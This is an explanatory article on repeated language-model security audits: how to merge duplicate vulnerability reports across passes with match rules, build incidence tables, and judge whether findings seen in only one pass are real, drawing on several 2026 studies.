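# Repeated language-model security audits: counting new findings, merging duplicates and estimating what remains

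## What repeated audit passes produce

In a repeated language-model security audit, someone runs a model several times over the same version of a program to look for security flaws, then combines the results. People repeat the search because a model reports partly different flaws each time. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes three identical runs on one web application that produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which tested newer models, none gave consistent results over three identical attempts, although Google's Gemini came close. The auditor therefore has several overlapping lists, with some wrong entries, and must decide how many distinct flaws the lists contain and whether another run is worth the money.

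### Vulnerabilities and model audits

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability by reading data, changing it or taking the system down. This definition comes from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rules for the organisations that assign public identifiers to vulnerabilities.

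*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) includes the code of a small test application that contains a real vulnerability and some code that only looks vulnerable. The real vulnerability is that the server adds whatever computer name a visitor types to the end of a `ping` command and runs it, so a visitor can type a second command after the name and the server will run that too. The application also puts a visitor's text into a database query, which is usually just as dangerous, but the function that receives the query only writes it to a log and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

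In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple model audit at the AI company Anthropic. They put a program and its source code in a container (an isolated computing environment) and start an agent there, a model that can open files, run commands and see the results before its next step. A one-paragraph prompt essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and either reports that there is no bug or submits a bug report with a demonstration. To cover a whole project, they start many agents, each on a different file, beginning with the files the model rated most likely to contain bugs. A final agent then checks whether each report is real and interesting.

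The *harness* is the software that hands out the files, supplies the tools and collects the results. Some harnesses have more stages. For example, the plugin in Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* maps the program's architecture and builds a threat model, an account of who might attack the program and how, before any agent starts looking for vulnerabilities.

A *pass* is one complete audit of a fixed version of the code by a model under a given setup. It can contain hundreds of agent sessions. Carlini and colleagues ran their setup about a thousand times over the operating system OpenBSD, but those runs are not a thousand passes because the agents started from different files. A *report* is one claimed vulnerability as written in one pass. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex Security, a typical report contains a description, a file and location, a criticality rating,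 the root cause and a suggested fix.

Two passes over identical code differ mainly because early random choices affect everything that follows. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how one different token can lead an agent to inspect a different file, which changes everything it sees afterwards. Semgrep saw this on one application, where the first run found a flaw in the code that handles users, while later runs concentrated on the modules for events and notes. Long sessions add to the differences because agents summarise their own history to save space and lose details such as function names. Passes also differ in how they judge the same code. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, gave a small OpenAI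 model the same 8,115 suspicious places in an image library ten times and asked only for a verdict on each. The verdict was the same all ten times for 93.1% of them. Changed verdicts on the rest, which were borderline cases, explained nearly all the findings that one pass reported and another missed.

### Four questions behind one count

Suppose three passes return 18 reports. The auditor might want to know any of the following:

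- Is a given report new to this audit, or does it describe a flaw that another pass has already reported?
- Is it real?
- Is it new to the world, or has someone else already found the flaw, and perhaps fixed it?
- How many flaws has no pass reported at all?

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. For example, a claim can recur in every run whether or not it is correct. Tal and colleagues ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on every test application. All 25 runs on the application described above reported the harmless database query as an attack route. On another application, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that was missing from the reference list, which came from Snyk's own conventional scanner. Tal and colleagues think this flaw is probably genuine and that the scanner missed it. Since both claims appeared in every run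 and neither matched the reference list, only inspecting the code could distinguish them. A *confirmed finding* is one that a person, a test or a working demonstration has shown to be a real vulnerability.

Auditors need another check to establish whether a finding is new to the world. Carlini and colleagues distinguish zero-days, which nobody previously knew about, from N-days, which are known but not yet widely patched. A model can correctly find an N-day without help, and the finding can be new to the audit even though the bug was already known elsewhere.

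A raw count of findings can be much larger than the number engineers need to act on. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the company's discovery harness produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then merged 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on. These counts don't show what share of all bugs the company finds, and Cloudflare declines to state one because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase. It does estimate that a single run finds only about half of what several would.

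### The incidence table

The auditor first has to merge reports of the same flaw, using a *match rule* to decide whether two reports match. The result is a set of *distinct findings*, which may or may not be real flaws. An *incidence table* has a row for each distinct finding and a column for each pass.

In the example below, pass A reported bugs 1 to 6, pass B reported 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, and pass C reported 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10.

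| Distinct finding | Pass A | Pass B | Pass C | Number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| 5 | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 |
| 6 | ✓ | | | 1 |
| 7 | | ✓ | | 1 |
| 8 | | ✓ | | 1 |
| 9 | | | ✓ | 1 |
| 10 | | | ✓ | 1 |

The 18 reports describe 10 distinct findings. Together these form the *union* of the three passes, which is the set of findings that at least one pass reported. Five findings (6 to 10) are *singletons*, reported by exactly one pass, and two (4 and 5) are *doubletons*, reported by exactly two. All three passes reported the other three findings.

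The *yield curve* plots the size of the union against the number of passes. It runs 6, 8, 10 in the order A, B, C and 6, 9, 10 in the order B, C, A. Because the passes are interchangeable, it makes sense to average over all possible orders, which gives 6, 8.3 and 10. Wu and colleagues do the equivalent with their ten passes.

The Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap between two passes, is the number of findings they share divided by the number of distinct findings across both. A and B share four findings out of eight, for an index of 0.5, while B and C share three out of nine, or 0.33. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each model twice, counted only validated findings, and reported indices from 0.35 to 0.83 in real audits.

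The vocabulary comes from ecology, where researchers face much the same problem with animals that turn up in some samples and not in others. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied it to automated software testing, with test inputs in place of captured animals. *Inventory statistics meet big data* explains that ecologists separate abundance data, which count individuals, from incidence data, which record only whether a species was present in each unit of effort. Strictly, a singleton is a species with one individual, while a species present in only one sample is a "unique" and a species present in two is a "duplicate". *Additive Diversity Partitioning of Fish in a Caribbean Coral Reef* uses the words this way. In security work, "duplicate" already means a repeated report, so "singleton" and "doubleton" cause less confusion.

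One audit pass can flag the same flaw several times, so the difference between the two kinds of data applies to audits too. In Wu and colleagues' first pass, 246 "buggy" verdicts referred to 138 locations. An incidence table marks each of those locations once for that pass.

The full table has ten columns, one for each pass, and 243 rows, one for each location. Each pass reported between 125 and 147 locations, but only 56 locations appeared in all ten passes, and 55 appeared in just one. Comparing only the totals would make the passes look more consistent than they were.

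### Saturation and completeness

An audit reaches *saturation* when further passes of the same kind add few or no distinct findings. The example has not reached it, since pass C still added two. If passes D, E and F returned no bugs beyond 1 to 10, the yield curve would be flat and the auditor could reasonably claim saturation.

That would be a statement about the model and harness, whereas completeness means that the audit has found every vulnerability in the code. The two differ because the setup limits what can be reported. The *reachable set* contains the findings that a given model and harness would report at least once if run indefinitely. It excludes any flaw the setup always misses and includes false alarms, like the query that goes nowhere. Statistical estimators based on the overlap between passes are meant to estimate the size of this set.

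*Recall* is the share of the vulnerabilities in the code that an audit finds. If eight of the ten findings in the example are real and the code contains 20 vulnerabilities, recall is 40%. Checking the findings can show that eight are real, but the total of 20 has to come from a source other than the incidence table.

Wu and colleagues could measure what repeated passes missed because they audited an old version of the image library Pillow, in which the maintainers have since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities. In their harness, rules derived from past vulnerabilities select the places in the code that the model will judge, and only five of the 21 reached the model. Over ten passes, it reported four of those five at least once. The rules never selected fourteen of the others, and a filter removed the remaining two, so no number of passes with this setup could find more than five of the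 21. This case is fairly extreme, because an agent that searches a repository freely has no such fixed limit, though there may still be flaws it never recognises.

A flat curve does not prove that the passes have found every flaw in the reachable set. A flaw that turns up in one pass out of a thousand belongs to that set, but ten passes have only about a 1% chance of reporting it.

### What to hold fixed and what to record

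The table's columns can be compared only if each pass repeats the same audit. Wu and colleagues kept the code version, the model, the software that ran it and the rules constant, and checked that every pass received the same candidates in the same batches, so they could attribute any later difference to the model's verdicts. An auditor with a less controlled setup may not be able to hold all of these conditions constant but can record them.

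| Item | What to keep for each pass |
|---|---|
| Code | The commit, which is the identifier of the exact version |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, sampling settings, date |
| Prompt | The full text, including any list of flaw types to look for |
| Harness | Version, tools, rules for assigning files, network access |
| Budget | The limits set, the tokens and time used, and whether every task finished |
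| Earlier results | Whether any agent could see reports or notes from a previous pass |
| Activity log | Files opened and commands run |

Two passes with the same model may still run under different settings. Cloudflare warns that providers can change the temperature (the setting that governs how random the draws are), caching and effort budgets within one model version. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* labels results where the first run used high reasoning effort and the second an adaptive maximum, so the overlap between those runs reflects a change of setting as well as chance. Passes can also differ at a temperature of zero. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider's batching of requests, and small numerical differences on its servers, can shift the probabilities before any token is drawn. The auditor needs passes that differ only by chance, since an identical second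 pass would add no findings.

The budget needs separate entries for the limits and the actual use, because use can vary even when the limits do not. Wu and colleagues' ten passes consumed between 679 and 794 million tokens each. Failures also need a note, because Cloudflare found that an error from a model provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text, and the harness then logs an empty run as a success. In the incidence table, such a run looks the same as a pass that examined the code and found nothing.

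When a cell is blank, as it is for pass A and bug 7, the activity log can show whether the agents opened the relevant file and saw nothing wrong or never opened it. The log can also help verify the marks. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) notes that an agent can name the right file in a report without having opened it, and recommends comparing the reported paths with the record of tool calls.

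Failing to record whether a pass had access to earlier results probably does the most damage. OpenAI chose not to start Codex Security from a conventional scanner's findings, partly because they can draw the agent back to regions the scanner already covered. Telling a pass to avoid known findings has the opposite effect and reduces overlap. If passes B and C had received the earlier reports and been told to skip those bugs, B would have returned only bugs 7 and 8, and C only 9 and 10. The union would still be ten, but all ten would be singletons, and the overlap that made bugs 1 to 3 look stable would have vanished. Cloudflare's harness has a stage that uses existing reports to improve future runs, which is a sensible way to find more bugs but means that later runs are no longer repetitions of the first.

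## Deciding whether two reports describe the same bug

The number of rows in an incidence table depends on the match rule. In the three-pass example, suppose bug 7, which only pass B reported, and bug 9, which only pass C reported, turn out to be the same flaw worded differently. The union then falls from ten to nine, the singletons fall from five to three, and the doubletons rise from two to three. The code and the passes have not changed, but the table now shows more overlap between passes, so any estimate based on that overlap will change too.

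### What "same" can mean

Suppose a server has a helper function, `copy_field`, that copies text from a network message into a 64-byte buffer without checking that the text fits. Longer text overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The helper is at line 40 of `util.c`, and the server calls it from five places. In `auth.c`, the function `login` calls it at lines 100 and 106, and `reset_password` calls it at line 112. In `files.c`, `upload` calls it at line 30 and `rename` at line 200.

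Pass A returns five reports, one for each call. Pass B returns two reports. One is about the helper itself, and the other is about an unrelated flaw at line 110 of `auth.c`, where `reset_password` doesn't check that the requester owns the account.

| Match rule | Pass A's five reports become | Joins B's helper report to them? | Joins the ownership flaw to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file and line | 5 findings | No | No |
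| Same file, within 10 lines | 3 findings | No | Yes |
| Same file and function | 4 findings | No | Yes |
| Same vulnerability type | 1 finding | Yes | No |
| Same crash location | 1 finding | Yes | No |
| Same root cause | 1 finding | Yes | No |
| Closed by the same fix | 1 finding, if the fix goes in the helper | Yes | No |

Matching by type works here only because the program has a single flaw of this type. If the image-handling code had its own overflow, matching by type would merge the two into one row. The 10-line rule can leave the grouping unclear. Reports at lines 100 and 112 don't match each other, but both match one at line 106. The table shows the result if the software merges all three.

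Grouping reports by root cause usually gives the same result as grouping them by fix, but a fix can be narrower or broader than the mistake it corrects. If five reports come from five calls to a helper function that lacks a length check, maintainers could add the check at each call instead of in the helper, and the reports would then need five fixes. Maintainers could also delete an obsolete page that contains both a database injection and a missing login check, closing two unrelated flaws with one fix. An auditor who groups reports by fix should therefore specify which fix they mean, and the best choice is probably the smallest change that corrects the original mistake.

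Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, use both versions. Their benchmark tests how well models find bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities, across whole code repositories. They credit a model with finding a known bug if one fix would resolve both that bug and the model's finding, or if one of the two is part of the other. They use a stricter test, which requires a shared root cause, to remove duplicates from their list of known bugs.

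### Matching by location and type

Rules based on location are easy to apply and give the same answer every time. Tal and colleagues counted how often findings recurred within one application and model configuration, using a signature of vulnerability type, file and line. This signature counts the five calls separately, but it also counts a single flaw as two whenever two runs give slightly different line numbers.

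The study matched findings to the reference list by vulnerability type alone. Of the 158 reference-matched findings, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared in only one. The study concluded that true positives were usually stable and the extra reports much noisier. Some of this contrast could come from using different matching rules for the two groups. If a run reports an unmatched finding at line 41 instead of line 40, it counts as a new finding that appears in only one run, whereas a reference match still counts as the same finding when its file or line changes, as long as the type stays the same. The difference in stability may well be real, but measuring it would require one rule for both groups.

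In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) matched findings from five repeated scans if they were in the same file and their line ranges were within 10 lines of each other. The scans came from Mjolnir, a system of agents that audits root-of-trust firmware, the code that checks the rest of a machine's software before it starts. Matching gave 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. They warn that the rule can merge distinct bugs in one function and split a single bug that two scans report at different locations.

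The test of whether Mjolnir had found known bugs used a stricter rule. A finding had to be in the right file, either fall within 30 lines of the defective code or name one of its functions, and contain at least one term from each of the bug's keyword groups. Keywords would separate the ownership flaw from the overflow two lines below it. But someone has to choose the keywords for each bug, so the rule cannot be used to compare findings nobody has seen before.

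Wu and colleagues match reports by file and enclosing function, which tolerates small differences in line numbers. They used this rule to compare their scanner, BugStone-E2E, with other tools on wolfSSL, an encryption library in which they could locate 64 vulnerabilities that the vendor had since disclosed. They tested the rule against 63 existing manual decisions about whether each of seven tool configurations had found each of nine vulnerabilities. The rule agreed with 59. Two of the four errors credited a tool with a vulnerability it had not identified, and the other two were missed matches. They describe the rule as coarser than matching by root cause, since one function can contain several flaws.

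Their ten passes over Pillow counted distinct locations, yet another unit. BugStone-E2E finds places that call risky functions, so it would list `copy_field` and its five callers much as pass A did. The 243 rows in that table may therefore represent fewer than 243 bugs. Counting by location can also undercount. In WordPress, five reports of stored cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker save a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, shared one file and line, so the scanner's registry merged them into one record.

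### Matching by crash

Duplicate reports were a problem before language-model audits. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs until something breaks, typically produces thousands of crashing inputs, many of which trigger the same bug (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025, *GPTrace*). The traditional solution is to compare stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program crashed, starting with the most recent.

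One bug can produce several stack traces if the program reaches it by different routes, so matching reports by trace can count it more than once. Matching can also count two bugs as one if both crash inside the same shared routine and produce similar traces. Comparing only the top of each trace makes overcounting less likely but undercounting more likely.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark in which models find bugs by making programs crash, identifies each crash by a signature made of the fault type and up to three function names, excluding functions from testing tools or system libraries. A crash counts only if three executions all fail with the same signature. In the `copy_field` example, this method would give four findings, because the two calls in `login` involve the same function names and the other three calls each involve different ones. According to the benchmark's documentation,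 a defect with several call paths can count more than once because the signature favours stability over identifying the root cause.

More recent methods apply language models to the traces. Herter and colleagues convert each trace and its memory-error report into an embedding, then group the crashes. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) trains a language model on stack traces to compare whole traces instead of isolated lines, and reports better rankings of likely duplicates than earlier methods.

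Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the Fuzzing Brain system for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* describes how the system combines a signature with model judgement to identify duplicates. If two demonstrations crash at the same file and line, the system treats them as duplicates. If the locations differ, it gives both crash reports to three language models and merges them if at least two classify them as redundant.

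The vote can correct the count when one bug crashes in two places, but not when two bugs crash in the same place, because the system has already discarded the second demonstration. Discarding it made sense in the contest, where redundant submissions lowered a team's score. An auditor who wants every bug fixed has more reason to worry about discarding a real one.

More fundamentally, these methods need a crash. The ownership flaw in `reset_password` doesn't cause one, because the server just carries out a stranger's request. Of the 34 known firmware bugs that MacDonald and colleagues studied, 15 involved missing authorisation, faulty authentication or signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it. Such bugs would often produce no crash from which to build a signature.

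### Matching by cause or fix

Mjolnir's Deduplicator agent merges reports that share a failure mechanism. MacDonald and colleagues give the example of several calls to one unprotected helper, so this rule would merge pass A's five reports into one finding. When the descriptions are ambiguous, the agent searches the code for shared helpers, macros or data structures.

The agent also compares new findings with those still open from earlier runs of the same project and marks repeats as duplicates, so maintainers don't have to read the same report every week. An incidence table, however, must record a repeat as a second sighting. Deleting it would inflate the number of singletons, as telling a pass to skip known bugs does. MacDonald and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by starting each run with an empty history.

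*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* describes more elaborate matching for reports from 24 combinations of model and runner:

1. Split any report that covers several problems into single claims, and keep a link to the original.
2. Use the file, line, title and description to retrieve findings that might match.
3. Assign each claim to an existing finding or create a new one, on the principle that one fix means one finding.
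4. Review the ambiguous cases, then check the whole list for missed merges and for findings that need splitting.

The study calls matching the hardest part of working at this scale, because models describe the same cause with different words and locations. Its final list has 1,091 entries, including 243 false positives. The last check for duplicates can change a count substantially. In one batch of 84 groups of reports that had passed review, it merged repeats into 55 findings already on the list and left only 27 new ones.

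Under the stricter rule in the instructions for DeepSec, the scanner used in that study, two findings are duplicates only if they describe the same vulnerability at the same location in the same file. The scanner would therefore keep the five calls separate, and later steps would merge them. This order seems sensible because a later step can still merge duplicates that the scanner missed, but a report lost in an early merge may never get a proper review.

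Splitting reports first keeps different bugs from being merged. Suppose one report describes both the overflow and the ownership flaw, a second describes only the overflow, and a third only the ownership flaw. Under Paina and colleagues' rule, the first report matches both of the others, since each describes part of what it covers, but the second and third don't match each other. Software that joins every connected pair would put all three in one row. Paina and colleagues point out that two reports can match a third without matching each other, although they do merge connected pairs when they combine repeated runs.

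### Comparing thousands of findings

Asking a model about every pair of findings becomes impractical as the number of findings grows. A set of *n* findings contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the findings roughly quadruples the pairs. The 18 reports in the three-pass example make 153 pairs, which one person could read through. The 13,841 findings in Cloudflare's validation system make about 96 million.

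Cloudflare checks for duplicate reports in two steps. The first uses ordinary code without a language model. For every file, function, trust boundary and rare word, the code lists the findings that mention it. (A trust boundary is a point where data from an untrusted source enters code that relies on it.) When a new finding arrives, the code looks up each item it mentions and collects the other findings listed there, which gives a short list of possible duplicates.

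In the second step, an agent reads the short list and checks whether a single fix would close several of the findings. In the `copy_field` example, pass A's report on `upload` and pass B's report on the helper name different files, so comparing file paths would not match them. Both reports would probably contain the word `copy_field`, which is rare in the rest of the program, so the index would match them. The agent could then see that a length check in the helper resolves both.

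Each record also has a key that stays the same across runs. If a later run finds the same bug, the system reopens the existing record instead of creating another.

Cloudflare merged 5,442 duplicates, 39% of the findings in the system. This percentage doesn't measure how much repeated passes overlap, because the discovery harness had already merged its own duplicates, the pool included findings from a second harness, and the 5,442 included findings that already had an internal ticket. Cloudflare also gives no error rate for the agent, so some of the merged findings could be separate bugs.

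Cloudflare advises against building a dedicated deduplication agent until duplicates become a serious burden, because people can compare findings by eye when there are only a few repositories.

### How well models match reports

Paina and colleagues have published the most detailed test of a model in this role. They also start with a short list of pairs, chosen using six measures of similarity. One compares line ranges, two use embeddings of the text, and three compare words, names and function calls, with more weight on rare ones. A pair goes to the model if any one score reaches its threshold. The model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives both reports, including their code snippets, and classifies them as duplicates or not.

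The test used 307 findings from three repositories, which made 17,177 pairs within the same repository. Experts had confirmed 67 of these as matches. The short list kept only 2.7% of the pairs but included all 67. In each of five runs, the model found 65 or 66 of the matches and wrongly accepted at most one other pair. On average, 98.8% of the pairs it accepted were true matches (precision), and it found 97.6% of the true matches (recall). All the errors involved three pairs for which it is debatable whether one fix would resolve both reports.

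Access to the code doesn't seem to help the judge much with bugs like these. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which could read all the code, agreed with Gemini on all but five of 452 pairs from another repository. A person reviewed those five and agreed with Gemini each time.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports a smaller test on security findings. Two doctoral students in security independently decided whether each of 50 findings matched a known vulnerability, and they agreed on all 50. A model judge gave the same answer on 48 and wrongly rejected a match on the other two. The researchers also checked every match the judge accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. With only 50 findings, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 86% and 99%.

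These results look much better than Cloudflare's experience or the harness study would suggest, perhaps partly because the tests were easier. Paina and colleagues' findings all had the same format: a file, line numbers, a description and a code snippet. They also came from code in languages that rule out most memory errors. The developer-assumptions study compared findings with known vulnerabilities, so at least one side of each pair was well understood. Neither test involved large numbers of reports from 24 configurations, with some reports combining several causes.

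A test on pairs can also make the final groups look more reliable than they are. Paina and colleagues used their method to merge findings from ten passes over 20 repositories. The model judged 180,287 pairs, and the merge reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 groups. In the validation test, the model had wrongly accepted at most one of about 400 non-matching pairs on the short list. If the same rate held here, the merge could contain up to about 400 wrong links, each of which could join two whole groups. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from very few errors. Paina and colleagues scored only pairs, so the accuracy of the 7,472 groups is unknown.

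The cost is modest if a short list limits which pairs are judged. The merge cost $1,007, or a little over half a cent per judged pair. At that price, judging Cloudflare's 96 million pairs would cost about $535,000. With a short list that produced about 6.5 pairs per finding, as it did for Paina and colleagues, the cost would be around $500.

People can still match reports by hand when there are few enough. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, two of the researchers searched each report for keywords such as the vulnerability class, file name or web address, then read the likely matches closely. They disagreed in fewer than five cases. They also counted the findings themselves whenever a model's stated total differed from the number it had described. Like an automatic short list, a keyword search can miss matches, because nobody closely reads a report that uses none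 of the expected words.

### Testing a match rule

An auditor can test a match rule by having people label a sample of report pairs as "same" or "different" and comparing their labels with the rule's. The labellers need access to the code and a written definition of "same" before they start, and they should not see the rule's decisions. It helps to have two labellers and to let them mark a pair as debatable, because some disagreements come from the definition and tuning the rule won't remove them.

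A purely random sample of pairs is almost useless because matches are rare. In Paina and colleagues' test, only one pair in 256 was a match, so a random sample of 200 pairs would contain fewer than one match on average. A rule that never merged anything would have been correct for about 99.6% of pairs. Most of the sample should therefore come from the short list, where the difficult decisions are.

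Suppose people label 300 pairs from the short list and call 60 of them the same. The rule merges 62 pairs, and the labellers agree with 57 of those merges. Two error rates follow:

- The wrong-merge rate is the share of the rule's merges that join different bugs. Here it is 5 out of 62, or 8%.
- The missed-merge rate is the share of true matches that the rule leaves apart. Here it is 3 out of 60, or 5%.

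The rule agrees with the labellers on 292 of the 300 pairs, or 97%. This figure makes the rule look better than either error rate does, and it doesn't show how the two rates differ. Wu and colleagues' 59 out of 63 has the same limitation and would be more informative alongside the number of true matches among the 63.

The missed-merge rate in this example covers only the short list, and the filter may have excluded some true matches before the rule was applied. Sampling the excluded pairs is a weak check, because if people read 300 of them and find no match, up to about 1% of the excluded pairs could still be matches. In Paina and colleagues' data, 1% of the 16,708 excluded pairs would be 167 matches, more than twice the 67 that the experts confirmed. To check for missed matches, they turned off the filter once and had the model judge every pair. It accepted none of the excluded ones. The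 whole validation, including four more runs on the short list, cost $94, so an auditor with a few hundred findings could afford to do the same.

The auditor should then read every report in the largest groups, which is a good way to find chains in which the first and last reports have little in common. Reading a few small groups chosen at random would show whether the problem is more widespread.

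### Why a wrong merge can hide an unfixed bug

A wrong merge can do more harm than a missed one. If the rule misses a merge, an engineer gets two tickets for one bug and loses some time before noticing that the second is already fixed. When it wrongly merges two bugs, one of them may never get a ticket. For example, the file-and-function rule merges the ownership flaw in `reset_password` with the overflow in the same function. If an engineer adds the length check and closes the record, strangers can still reset other people's passwords.

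Merging can do more harm when the report kept from a group is a false alarm. Mjolnir merges duplicates before its reviewing agent sees them, so if a real bug were merged into a mistaken report, rejecting that report would discard both. There is some evidence that Mjolnir's own agent doesn't do this often. It closed none of the known bugs that the auditing agents had found (18 with one Gemini model and 19 with another). Other systems may be less reliable. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* reports that the tool lost one known vulnerability when it consolidated its findings.

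A later pass may uncover a hidden bug again. Cloudflare's system reopens the old record when a run finds the bug again. Mjolnir compares new findings only with open ones, so a report that arrives after the first bug is fixed can appear as new. Both safeguards depend on another pass finding the bug, which is least likely for findings that turn up only once.

A better safeguard is to keep every original report attached to the merged finding, with its location and demonstration, and to run all the demonstrations again once a fix is ready. If the fix for one report stops every other demonstration in the group, the merge was probably right. If one still works, either the fix is incomplete or that report describes another bug. Sheng and colleagues describe a similar test for patches in the AI Cyber Challenge, where a team's patch had to stop every valid demonstration submitted for that vulnerability,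 including those from other teams.

The test can mislead if a patch breaks the program or disables the whole feature, because every demonstration will then fail. Wu and colleagues guard against a broken build by removing the patch and checking that the demonstration works again, but someone still has to read the patch to see whether it is too broad. Cloudflare requires a demonstration and a proposed patch for every confirmed finding, so it already has what the test needs. If a report has no working demonstration, someone has to check it against the patched code by hand before closing it.

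## Checking whether findings seen in only one pass are real

After the auditor merges the reports, some findings have marks from several passes and others from just one. Treating the marks as votes works only if real flaws recur more often than false alarms do. In the three-pass example, voting would mean trusting findings 1 to 3, which every pass reported, and dropping the singletons, 6 to 10.

### How often findings recurred in the Snyk study

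The benchmark by Tal and colleagues is the most direct attempt to compare the two. It uses 10 small JavaScript web applications, ranging from single-file snippets to a to-do app with about 380 lines of JavaScript. The reference list from Snyk's scanner contains 44 vulnerabilities. Claude ran five times on each application in each of the five configurations, for a total of 250 runs. All runs used the same prompt and had no access to the list.

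| Configuration | Matched the list | Of these, in all five runs | Not on the list | Of these, in one run only | Of these, in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 158 | 134 | 161 | 80 | 22 |

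At face value, recurrence looks like strong evidence that a finding is real. Of the 156 findings that appeared in all five runs, 134 (86%) matched the reference list. Only 24 matched findings appeared in fewer than five runs. Even if all 24 appeared in only one run, at most 23% of single-run findings matched.

But the counts varied widely by configuration. The two Opus 4.6 configurations together produced 11 unmatched findings, only one of them a singleton, while Sonnet 4.6 Medium alone produced 37 unmatched singletons. Opus 4.6 runs also found fewer of the reference vulnerabilities, about 68% on average, compared with about 81% for Sonnet runs. A short list of singletons can therefore mean that the model reports findings selectively, and some of those it leaves out may be real.

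The main limitation is that the reference list came from the vendor's own scanner, so an unmatched finding isn't necessarily false. In Paina and colleagues' benchmark, which covers bugs of all kinds, fewer than 9% of any model's findings matched the list of bugs that maintainers later fixed. But a panel of models checked a sample and confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings, compared with 96% of the matched ones. A person graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that neither considered inconclusive. Tal and colleagues did not check their 161 unmatched findings this way.

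The stricter match rule for unmatched findings also makes them look less stable, because if the line number shifts between passes, one finding could be counted as several, each seen in only one pass.

### Two claims that appeared in every run

Two database claims appeared in all 25 runs on their respective applications, and both were unmatched. One was the harmless query. The other was in the to-do app, where a delete function adds an ID directly to a database command and runs it. Tal and colleagues think this one is a real flaw.

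These two claims may also make up much of the most stable group, the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in all five runs. The study counted findings separately for each configuration, so a claim that all five configurations reported in every run would count five times. If the line numbers stayed the same, the two claims account for 10 of the 22. Five of those ten would be wrong and the other five probably right, although all ten appeared in every run.

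Recurrence shows that a model interprets a piece of code consistently. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which findings to check first, but recurring findings still need to be checked.

### Why real flaws can look like noise

Suppose each pass has a 10% chance of reporting a certain real flaw, independently of the others. Over five passes, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33%. So if the flaw is reported at all, it has an 80% chance of being a singleton. A false alarm that each pass had a 10% chance of raising would be a singleton just as often, so the incidence table could not distinguish the two.

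Counting how many runs report a finding can help separate real flaws from false alarms only if each run is generally less likely to report a given false alarm than a given real flaw. This may well be true of obvious flaws, which most runs find. The matched findings in the Snyk study were obvious flaws, since a conventional scanner could find them too and the models did best on familiar patterns such as command injection and hardcoded passwords.

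Models find subtler flaws less consistently. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* reports a test of 50 models, with ten runs each, on 50 publicly known vulnerabilities. All 50 are real, but a single pass with the strongest model would be expected to find only 26.7 of them. The researchers chose these vulnerabilities because models detect them inconsistently, so the result doesn't show how common such flaws are. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* didn't select for inconsistency in this way, but most models were still about as consistent as a coin flip at finding a known flaw when they checked the same web plugin repeatedly.

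False alarms can also recur consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined whether agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness on general questions. The correlation was positive but weak, between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect. On one benchmark of hard science questions, 48% of a leading model's high-agreement answers were wrong. Many confident errors also recurred under different prompts and, in a smaller exploratory check, with models from other companies. These percentages may not apply to code, but the harmless query in the Snyk study looks like the same problem. The model misread the code in the same way each time, so 25 reports provided little more evidence than one.

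### Levels of confirmation

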